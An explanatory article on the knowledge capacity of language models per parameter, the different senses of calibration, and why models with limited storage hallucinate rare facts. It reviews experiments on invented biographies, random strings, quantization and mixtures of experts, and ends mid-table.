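# Knowledge Capacity per Parameter and Statistical Lower Bounds on Hallucination

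## What do storing a fact, being calibrated and hallucinating mean?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Such programs answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce false answers that look exactly like the correct ones, which researchers call hallucinations or fabrications. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

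One line of research measures how much factual knowledge a network can hold for its size, and another proves that certain models must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate. Both use ordinary words in narrow senses, and "calibrated" has at least three such senses.

### Parameters and training

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn input into output. Training sets their values. "Small" and "large" models differ in how many parameters they have. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, for example, have 8, 70 and 405 billion.

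Training has two stages. During pretraining, the network goes through a very large body of text and predicts each word (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word) from the words before it. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next word a higher probability. The product of the next-word probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for preferred answers. Developers also use this stage to discourage falsehoods.

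Ordinary pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard works well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that generates whole sentences of this kind at random will produce mostly false ones, even though they all read as natural English.

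### Facts measured in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log2 N bits. A birthday among 365 equally likely days therefore carries log2 365, or about 8.5 bits. The figure falls between 8 and 9 because eight yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 256 days and nine can distinguish up to 512.

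The same arithmetic applies to partial knowledge. If a model puts probability p on the right day, it still lacks log2(1/p) bits. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the year lacks all 8.5 bits, so it has stored nothing. One that puts half its probability on the right day lacks 1 bit and has stored about 7.5. A model could put a high probability on one person's date by luck, so experimenters average over many people.

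Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a piece of knowledge as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). The number of bits in a triple depends on how many values the attribute could have taken, so a passport number holds more bits than a gender. In the invented biographies they train their models on, a full birth date has 67,200 possible values and holds about 16 bits, while a university has 300 and holds about 8. The city where a person works adds no bits because it is determined by the location of the employer's headquarters.

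Bits per parameter is the number of bits a model has stored divided by its number of parameters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, a model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits scores 2.2. In their experiments, the ceiling for a thoroughly trained model was near 2, and a later estimate by another method is about 3.6. A birthday counts as stored here only if the model can give it in answer to a question, not just repeat word for word the sentence it learned it from.

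### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The working city in those biographies takes up no storage of its own because a rule determines it. Facts of this kind are systematic. Kalai and Vempala's example is that 572 is less than 120,523. A model that has learned to compare numbers gets this right without having seen the pair, and the rule takes up no more storage for a billion comparisons than for ten. Spelling is mostly systematic too.

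Birthdays follow no pattern, so memorising a million of them doesn't help anyone guess the next one, and the list can't be compressed. Storing a million birthdays takes about 8.5 million bits. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article published alongside the preprint of the same name, uses photographs of pets to illustrate the difference between learnable patterns and arbitrary facts. Given enough labelled pictures, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however advanced it is. Extra parameters can help with birthdays only by providing more room to memorise them.

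Models do get systematic facts wrong, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. The answer is sitting in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. No such procedure will recover a birthday that the network never stored. (Whether the miscount is a hallucination at all is a matter of taste. Kalai and colleagues count it as one, while Kalai and Vempala observe that people often file such mistakes under reasoning or arithmetic errors.)

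Arbitrary facts can be well known. No rule makes Canberra rather than Sydney the capital of Australia, yet models seldom get capitals wrong because the training text repeats them often, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out. The risk of hallucination comes from arbitrary facts that the text rarely mentions, and the theorems measure it by the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

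### Three senses of "calibrated"

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. This is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. Similarly, a language model can be calibrated and know nothing. What calibration means for a language model depends on which probabilities one checks and what one compares them with.

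*Text calibration* concerns a base model's probabilities over texts. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability of about z appear, on average, in about a fraction z of natural text. Kalai and colleagues use a weaker condition. They fix a single probability cut-off and compare the share of real text that the model scores above it with the share of the model's own output that it scores above it. Pretraining pushes these two shares together because, while they differ, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

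A text-calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday spreads its probability evenly over the calendar. Whenever it states a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model is fabricating even though it has no defect as a predictor.

*Confidence calibration* means that a model's stated confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Of the answers it gives with 75% confidence, for example, three quarters should be right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. The models they tested, all from 2024, consistently overstated their confidence, the smaller ones more than the larger. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and checked whether the frequency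 of the most common answer matched its accuracy. This test needs no stated percentage, so it is closer to text calibration. For the unseen birthday, a model that names a random day and says it is 1/365 sure passes the stated-confidence test perfectly.

*Behavioural calibration*, a name that Kalai and colleagues proposed in the preprint, concerns when the model answers at all. The instructions state a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

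p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, at 0.75 three, at 0.9 nine. A behaviourally calibrated model answers when it is more than t likely to be right and abstains otherwise, without ever having to put a number on its confidence. Asked for the unseen birthday, it abstains at any threshold above 1/365.

A model that doesn't know a date can make one up, hedge heavily or give none, and each response can pass for the behavior of a "calibrated model". The different senses of "calibrated" are easy to confuse. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models, since they should not hallucinate, "should be poorly calibrated". OpenAI's article on the same research presents calibration as a reason for optimism, because being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, so a small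 model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. These claims would conflict if calibration meant the same thing in both, but the paper means text calibration and the article means a model's grasp of its own limits.

Two well-known charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before post-training and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala reprint them to support their theory, but add that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration from calibration over four lettered options. The charts do not show that post-training leaves a model unable to tell when it should abstain.

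### Hallucination and how to count it

In the lower bounds, a hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests developed mainly at Meta, defines hallucination instead as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, to separate it from factual error. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games the answer is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. The choice of definition matters little for the theorems, because they assume training data free of errors, and a false statement cannot be consistent with data that contains only truths.

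The phrase "presented as fact" also matters, because benchmarks treat hedged wrong answers differently. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, classes a wrong answer given with evident hesitation as an error and reserves "hallucination" for confident wrong answers. Wei and colleagues mark an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect even if the model hedges it. A model that learned to hedge its wrong answers would therefore improve on *HalluScore* but not on Wei and colleagues' test.

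Even with an agreed definition of hallucination, published "hallucination rates" have different denominators. For example, a model might answer 30 out of 100 questions correctly, answer 20 incorrectly and abstain on 50.

- Errors per question: 20 out of 100, or 20%. OpenAI reports SimpleQA results this way.
- Errors per attempt: 20 out of the 50 questions it tried, or 40%. This is the rate in Bang and colleagues' test of short answers.
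- Errors per miss: 20 out of the 70 questions it did not get right, or 29%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, use this rate, with partly correct answers among the misses. So do the makers of *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants with long-term memory.

The choice of denominator can change which model looks worse. The table applies all three denominators to the invented model and to two real models from 2024. The missing figures are calculated from Bang and colleagues' results on short questions drawn from Wikipedia.

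| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per question | Errors per attempt | Errors per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 8% | 83% | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 4% | 43% | 45% | 91% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama makes slightly more errors per attempt than GPT-4o, but only about a fifth as many per question and about a tenth as many per miss. It also answers almost no questions, which none of the three error rates shows.

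Errors per attempt are useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Errors per question describe the overall harm from a stream of queries. Errors per miss come closest to isolating the tendency to guess, since they leave out every question the model got right. However, a model that never abstains scores 100% on this last rate however accurate it is. If it gets 99 questions right and one wrong, its only miss is an error.

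Whether small models are bound to fabricate therefore depends on what they cannot know and what they say when they do not know. A small model stores only a few bits per parameter, which limits how many arbitrary facts it can hold, and it will lack others because the training text mentioned them once or never. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of entities and their relations, shows that two models of similar size can do equally well on what they know but respond differently when they do not know. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%.

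## How many bits of knowledge can a network store per parameter?

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model can't hold more than 16 bits per parameter. Trained models hold far less knowledge than that. Researchers have measured how much by training networks from scratch on invented data whose information content they could calculate exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies and found a ceiling near 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used strings of random tokens and later estimated about 3.6 bits.

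### A million invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li's generator draws each person's attributes independently and at random, so their bits simply add up.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

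The model also has to store which names occur, out of the 160 million that the generator can pick. With a million people, one in 160 possible names is in use, so each name takes log2 160, or about 7.3 bits. Together with the attributes, each person takes about 54.9 bits, and a million people take about 55 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them requires about 27 million parameters, less than a quarter of the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model (2019).

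To turn the attributes into English, the generator picks one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the sentences. It repeats this each time a person appears in the training data, so the model almost never sees the same biography twice.

### From loss to bits

A trained model often half-knows a value, so Allen-Zhu and Li work from its loss. The loss on a piece of text is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. Divided by ln 2, it is the number of bits the model still lacks. An average over every word of a biography would be misleading, because phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" carry no facts. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up only the loss on the names and the attribute values. Their Theorem 3.2 converts these losses into a minimum number of bits that the parameters must contain. On average over random datasets, and up to corrections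 that become negligible as the dataset grows,

log2 |W| ≥ N log2 [(N0 − N) / e^(name loss)]  
+ NK log2 [D^C / e^(value loss)]  
+ KD log2 [(T^L − D) / (D × e^(first-chunk loss))].

Here |W| is the number of different settings that the parameters can take together, so log2 |W| is the number of bits in them.

The top line counts what the model has learned about names. The N people have names from a pool of N0. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so the best it can do is give each of the N names a probability of 1/N. Its name loss is then ln N, and each name contributes log2 [(N0 − N)/N] bits. For a million people, this gives the 7.3 bits calculated above.

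The middle line counts the bits of knowledge about the values. Each person has K attributes, and each attribute's value consists of C chunks, such as the month, day and year of a date. Each chunk has D options, so a value carries log2 D^C bits. If a model predicts every value correctly with certainty, its value loss is zero and all of these bits count. None count if it assigns equal probability to every possible value, which gives a loss of ln D^C.

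The last line counts the bits needed to learn the vocabulary that the values come from. A chunk is a string of L tokens, each from a set of T, so T^L strings are possible and the model has to learn which D of them are in use. For universities, this would mean learning the 300 names. Allen-Zhu and Li leave this line out for the biographies, as if the models already knew the lists.

The proof starts from a counting argument. A table of a million birthdays, with 365 options each, can be filled in 365^1,000,000 ways. Once we fix any random draws the model makes when it answers, each setting of its parameters produces a single table. A model that could learn any of the tables perfectly therefore needs at least as many settings as there are tables, so its parameters must hold about 8.5 million bits or more. Allen-Zhu and Li extend the count to models that give the right value only with some probability.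 The argument requires random data, because a designer could build any one fixed table into the network's architecture and need no parameters.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained lightly modernised versions of GPT-2, with 1 million to half a billion parameters, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, though not always in the same words, and each appearance is called an exposure. They divided the bits from the theorem by the number of parameters. This ratio peaked at 2 or more bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models whose dataset required at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything in it. For near-perfect recall of the million people, about 30 million parameters is therefore a safer plan than 27 million.

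The network's architecture hardly affected how much it stored per parameter. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Networks without any MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter, although many researchers had thought that those layers store the facts. The Llama and Mistral designs came close to 2 bits as well. Depth and width made no difference, except that single-layer networks stored slightly less. Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the biographies with lists of numbered IDs and varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the number of options over wide ranges. The peak capacity was again at least 2 bits per parameter.

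Two details of the set-up affect how well the 2-bit figure applies to other models. GPT-2 has a vector of parameters for each of about 50,000 tokens, but the biographies use only 3,275 of them, and Allen-Zhu and Li leave the unused vectors out of the parameter count. This is reasonable because the unused vectors play no part in the task, but it reduces the smallest GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. Counting all its parameters would lower 2 bits per parameter to about 1.4. The evidence is also thinner for large datasets. A single run with 10 million people took 64 Nvidia A100 chips 8.5 days, so for each dataset of 2 million people or more, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one size of model, chosen to be near the 2-bit limit.

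Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the models could answer questions about these facts and not just recite them. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the model the format of the questions but nothing about the people in the test, so any right answers had to come from the biographies. The models could answer the questions, and only those at the capacity limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

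The check was necessary because a model can store many bits per parameter and still fail it. In a variant of the experiment, models saw one fixed biography of each person 1,000 times. These models also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but Allen-Zhu and Li had previously found that models trained on this kind of text can answer almost no questions about it. Varying the wording made the facts usable without reducing capacity.

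### Random strings

Morris and colleagues wanted to know how much a model retains of the particular texts it has seen. A model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have memorised the answer or worked it out. To separate memorisation from generalisation, they used compression. With a language model, one can encode a passage in about log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the model gives to it. Suppose that a reference model, which captures the general patterns of the data, gives the passage probability r, and that the trained model gives it q. Then

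memorised bits = log2 (1/r) − log2 [1/max(r, q)].

A good reference model already predicts the value of 2^100, so the trained model saves almost no bits in encoding it, and the answer counts as generalisation. A stranger's phone number counts as memorisation because only a model trained on it can predict it.

For ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model, but random strings avoid this problem. Morris and colleagues made strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely tokens, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. The strings have no patterns to learn, so every bit saved is a memorised bit. The amount memorised is then the full information minus what the model still lacks, the same subtraction as in the middle line of Theorem 3.2.

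They trained GPT-2-style networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of memorised bits rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. This maximum grew in proportion to the number of parameters, with a slope of 3.64 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. The paper's abstract mentions models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the 3.64 figure comes from models at least 75 times smaller than that. The largest models were used only to test a formula for how well one can tell whether a text was in the training data.

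One chart caption gives a 6.86-million-parameter model a capacity of "23.9 MB", but the unit should be binary megabits (2^20 bits each). The paper's table of results lists 25.1 million bits for the same model, or 3.65 per parameter, which equals 23.9 binary megabits. The model can't hold 23.9 megabytes, because its parameters take up only 13.7 megabytes at 16 bits each.

Storing the parameters more precisely added little capacity. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the average capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a 9% gain for twice the storage. All these values are lower bounds, since training isn't guaranteed to find the best setting of the parameters.

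Once a model is full, adding more strings spreads the same total number of bits over all of them, so the model retains less of each. Suppose it did the same with birthdays and kept half of the 8.5 bits for each person. It would narrow each birthday down to about 19 equally likely days, and if it had to name one, it would be wrong 18 times out of 19. A model that kept half of the birthdays complete and dropped the rest would store the same number of bits but get half of the questions right. Bits per parameter alone therefore don't determine how often an overfull model errs.

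Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on short passages of real text from the web and found that memorisation rose until the models' capacity was used up, then fell as the models replaced details of individual passages with patterns that many passages share. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the capacity and improved once the dataset exceeded it. The preprint's abstract calls this change "grokking", a word for generalisation that sets in late in training. *How much can language models memorize?*, the version at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter but drops the word.

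The models still memorised some passages, mostly unusual ones. Of the 20 passages that one model had memorised best, 17 contained text in a foreign script, and the model could reproduce a whole Japanese passage from its first token. Arbitrary facts can't be compressed, so a model without room for them has to lose some of the information.

### Why the two figures differ

Morris and colleagues call their figure slightly larger than the earlier one, which they say came from quantization (rounding the parameters to fewer bits). Allen-Zhu and Li actually calculated the earlier figure from the loss and tested rounding in a separate experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models whose size is undisclosed from the facts they know, describes 3.6 as a refinement of 2 and combines the two into a range of 2 to 4, although the experiments behind them measured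 different things.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Biographies in English | Random strings |
| What counts | Names and attribute values | Every token |
| Times the model sees each item | 1,000 | About 57,000 |
| Parameters | 1 million to 0.5 billion | 0.1 million to 20 million |
| Bits per parameter | About 2 | About 3.6 |

The figure of 57,000 exposures per string is an estimate for the 6.86-million-parameter model. It comes from dividing the number of strings processed in training (a million steps of 2,048 strings each) by the number needed to fill the model, about 35,700. Some of the gap may come from this much longer training. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that going beyond 1,000 exposures would raise their figure, because the loss had levelled off by then, though they didn't test this.

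The data also differ in how densely they carry information. A random string has 704 bits in 64 tokens. The sample biography that Allen-Zhu and Li print has about 55 bits in 54 words, and a model learning it also has to handle English sentences that don't count toward its measured capacity. The model must also connect a name with five or six separate values, whereas with a random string it only has to continue the sequence. Varied wording is probably not the cause, since the fixed biographies didn't do better. Neither paper separates the remaining causes.

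A later experiment shows how much such a measurement depends on training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the random-string method to adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model and train without changing the original parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, which matches the biography result only by coincidence. The adapter trained for at most 16,000 steps, and its highest measurement came from the largest dataset, so its capacity may well be higher. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest dataset gave a measurement of zero. Training had cut the code length of a random string from 1,068 bits to about 840, but the method counts only reductions below 704 bits.

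The figure of 2 bits per parameter is more relevant for facts that a model should be able to state when asked, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured it using facts in ordinary sentences and tested recall with questions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the million people would fit into about 15 million parameters, but no one has shown a model storing biographies that densely.

### Why storage grows with the number of parameters

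Both experiments found that capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) explains this using a much simpler model, a single matrix.

A d × d matrix can store facts if every question and every answer has its own random vector of d numbers. The matrix is the sum of one d × d table for each fact, made by multiplying every number in the answer's vector by every number in the question's vector. Multiplying the matrix by a question's vector gives the right answer's vector plus some noise from the other facts, because random vectors overlap a little. The retrieved answer is the one whose vector fits this result best. Vectors with no overlap would produce no noise, but only d of them fit into d dimensions, so the matrix would hold only d facts. With a little overlap, it can hold close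 to d² facts, which is its number of parameters.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out exactly how many. With n facts in the matrix, the right answer scores about 1, while a wrong answer's score is noise of typical size √n/d. But the right answer has to beat all the wrong ones, and the largest of n noisy scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. Retrieval therefore breaks down when

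√(2n ln n)/d = 1, or d² = 2n ln n.

This argument is rough, but Barnfield and colleagues prove that the threshold is correct for large matrices and that no choice of matrix does better. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reaches the same threshold with methods from statistical physics and extends the theory to two-layer linear networks.

The number of bits a matrix can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. The parameters needed per fact grow with the logarithm of the number of facts, but so do the bits each fact carries, because it picks out one answer from a longer list. A matrix with d = 1,000 has a million parameters and holds about 46,500 facts. Each fact carries log2 46,500, or about 15.5 bits, so the matrix stores about 720,000 bits, or 0.72 per parameter. This ratio is 1/(2 ln 2) for a matrix of any size.

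Trained transformers store about three times as much per parameter as the matrix does for biographies, and five times as much for random strings. They have some advantages over the matrix, such as several layers and trainable vectors. The theory therefore explains why capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters, but not how many bits each parameter stores.

Nichani and colleagues extend the argument to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. In their task, a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", appear among irrelevant tokens, and the network has to produce the answer. They prove that it can store all the facts if either the attention layer or the MLP layer has roughly as many parameters as there are facts. In their experiments, a larger attention layer could make up for a smaller MLP layer, as long as the attention layer was big enough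 to find the subject and the relation. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that networks without MLP layers store as much per parameter as networks with them.

They also prove a limit that applies to every kind of memory. If each fact is an independent choice among M answers, B bits can store B/log2 M facts. No B-bit memory can have a lower average loss than one that stores that many of the most frequent facts and guesses evenly on the rest.

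Lookup in these models always returns the highest-scoring answer, even if the matrix never stored the fact, so it can't abstain. Barnfield and colleagues show that when a matrix is loaded past the threshold, the right answer can still rank near the top of the list of candidate answers, which helps if later layers narrow the list. If they don't, the model may output a wrong answer that scored slightly higher.

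Nichani and colleagues observed something similar during training. Their simplified transformer first learned which answers go with a relation and only later which answer goes with a subject. In between, when asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country. They call this stage hallucination. Their proof assumes many more subjects than relations and a simplified form of attention, but they saw the same plateau in an experiment with ordinary attention. Their networks got past this stage with more training, but a network without room for the individual facts would not, because it could base its answers only on the relation.

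### Would Wikipedia fit into 7 billion parameters?

Allen-Zhu and Li extend the straight line to a model with 7 billion parameters, 14 times as many as the largest they trained. Such a model could hold 14 billion bits, which they say is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined.

They document the length of these texts fairly well. Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. For the textbooks, they counted the titles in three large publishers' catalogues, rounded up to 100,000, and assumed 160,000 words per book, for a total of 16 billion words. They give much less support for their conversion from words to bits. They write only that they "believe" the 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word, and they offer no measurement.

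Their own biographies provide a rough test. They contain about 55 bits in 54 words, or about 1 bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain about 20 billion bits and need a model with 10 billion parameters. Real texts could well be less dense, because they repeat themselves and spend many words on explanation. Many of the school textbooks are also near-copies that the publisher adapts for different US states. The claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on a guess about how dense the texts are. It is safer for Wikipedia alone, which would need only about 2.3 billion parameters at 1 bit per word.

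According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues found in 2024 that fact storage grows linearly with model size, but that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes over the data. This requirement is far larger than the estimate of 2 bits per parameter suggests, but it doesn't directly contradict that estimate. Wikidata covers many more people, places and objects than Wikipedia has articles about, and 100 passes are a tenth of the exposures behind the 2-bit figure.

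The 14 billion bits also depend on the model storing nothing else and being trained on every fact 1,000 times. Ordinary training text doesn't repeat obscure facts nearly that often. At 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would store about 7 billion bits.

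## How much of that capacity holds rare facts in practice?

The ceiling of 2 bits per parameter comes from unusually favourable conditions. The training data contained only biographies, the models were trained on each person 1,000 times, and each parameter was stored as a 16-bit number. A model that runs on a laptop was trained mostly on web pages, which mention most people and places far less often. Its publisher may also have rounded the parameters to 4 bits to fit the model into memory. Allen-Zhu and Li changed these conditions one at a time and measured the effect on capacity.

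A laptop with 4 gigabytes (32 billion bits) to spare for a model has room for 2 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 4 billion at 8 bits or 8 billion at 4 bits.

### Facts that appear 100 times

The models reached 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures to each fact. At that rate, a laptop model with 4 billion parameters could hold 4 billion bits, half as much as with 1,000 exposures. An exposure is one mention of a fact, not one pass over the data. A single pass through a large crawl of the web may contain the capital of the United States a million times and the mayor of a village once.

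Network design made no difference at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, Llama and Mistral networks stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li swapped components between the designs and traced the gap to the gated MLP, a variant of the MLP layer that takes longer to train because it is less stable. At 100 exposures, a Llama-type laptop model would store closer to 0.8 bits per parameter.

Real facts need many repetitions too. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained networks with up to half a billion parameters on a commercial table of 10 million companies, with columns such as founding date and legal representative. They counted a fact as memorised only if the model gave the value exactly, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model could learn 95%. This capacity grew linearly with model size. A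 line fitted to models with at most 38 million parameters (leaving out the token vectors) also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. The effect of repetition followed the curve

capacity = C* − a × e^(−b × passes),

where C* is the limit for endless training and a and b are constants. Capacity levelled off at around 1,000 passes. Below about 35 passes, the models memorised almost nothing accurately. They may still have stored a few bits about each value, but a user who asks for a date gains little from that.

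Lu and colleagues estimated that storing all of Wikidata would take a trillion parameters. They repeated the experiment with Wikidata facts, at 100 passes, and extended the straight line. Wikidata holds about 15 billion facts, so the estimate implies about 67 parameters per fact. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter laptop model would hold about 60 million facts, or 0.4% of Wikidata. The estimate is rough because the line extends to a model more than 3,000 times larger than the largest they trained. It also suggests that models store Wikidata facts much less efficiently than facts in the biographies. The strict definition of capacity may explain part of the difference, and many Wikidata values are probably longer than those in the biographies.

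Larger models also seem to need fewer repetitions than small ones. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorise sequences earlier in training, even when the data have no statistical structure. A small model is therefore at a disadvantage with a fact that appears only a few dozen times, because it has less capacity and learns more slowly.

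Two further results from Lu and colleagues suggest that models use storage wastefully when they learn from ordinary text. They trained a model to give a company's registration number from its name and also the name from the number. Learning the same facts in both directions was as hard as learning two unrelated sets of facts. Facts that the model could have derived, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, were also as hard to learn as unrelated ones. Only closely related attributes of one company, such as its type and the code for that type, shared storage.

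The order of the training data also matters. Lu and colleagues trained a model only on book authors, and it learned 76.1% of them. When they then trained it on company longitudes, it forgot all the authors. When the longitudes came first, the model learned only 13.1% of the authors. Pretraining normally mixes its sources, so forgetting is unlikely to be this complete. But if a fact appears a few times early in training and never again, no later example can restore it.

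### Rounding the parameters

Developers often shrink a finished model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained 16-bit models to 8 bits and found no noticeable loss of capacity, even in models that were already full. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Using fewer bits per parameter also lets more parameters fit in the same amount of memory. The table shows how much knowledge would fit into the laptop's 4 gigabytes at 1,000 exposures per fact.

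| Bits per stored parameter | Parameters that fit | Knowledge per parameter | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 billion | 2 bits | 4 billion bits |
| 8 | 4 billion | 2 bits | 8 billion bits |
| 4 | 8 billion | 0.7 bits | 5.6 billion bits |

On these figures, a laptop model with 4 billion parameters at 8 bits could store more facts than one with 8 billion at 4 bits, though the larger model may still be better at other things. The 4-bit result comes from a single method, GPTQ, which rounds a model's weights after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need the rounding built into training.

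### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and only one or a few of them process any given token. This makes the model faster because most of its parameters are unused at each step. Publishers therefore often report both the total number of parameters and the number active per token.

Allen-Zhu and Li built a GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Its capacity per total parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 at 100, compared with about 11 if idle parameters stored nothing. Total size is therefore a better guide than active size to how many facts such a model can hold. At 1,000 exposures, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, should store about as much as an ordinary model with 23 billion.

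A mixture-of-experts design helps less on a laptop, because every expert has to be in memory even though few are active at a time. With 4 billion parameters at 8 bits, a 32-expert model would run faster than a dense model of the same size but store about 6 billion bits of knowledge instead of 8 billion.

### Useful facts among junk

The largest losses came from the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li drew one eighth of the tokens from the usual biographies and the rest from biographies of 100 million other invented people. Each of these other people appeared less than once on average, so the models had practically no chance to learn about them. Training ran eight times as long, so each person in the usual biographies still appeared 100 times. Even so, the models stored only one twentieth as much about the people in the usual biographies as models trained without the extra ones.

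With 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the capacity loss shrank to factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3, all relative to 100 exposures without junk. A model trained on each useful fact 1,000 times among junk therefore stored less than one trained on it 100 times in clean text. The table converts the factors into approximate bits per parameter, with gaps where Allen-Zhu and Li give no figure.

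| Exposures of each useful fact | No junk | Seven eighths junk | Same junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | | 0.67 | |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | |

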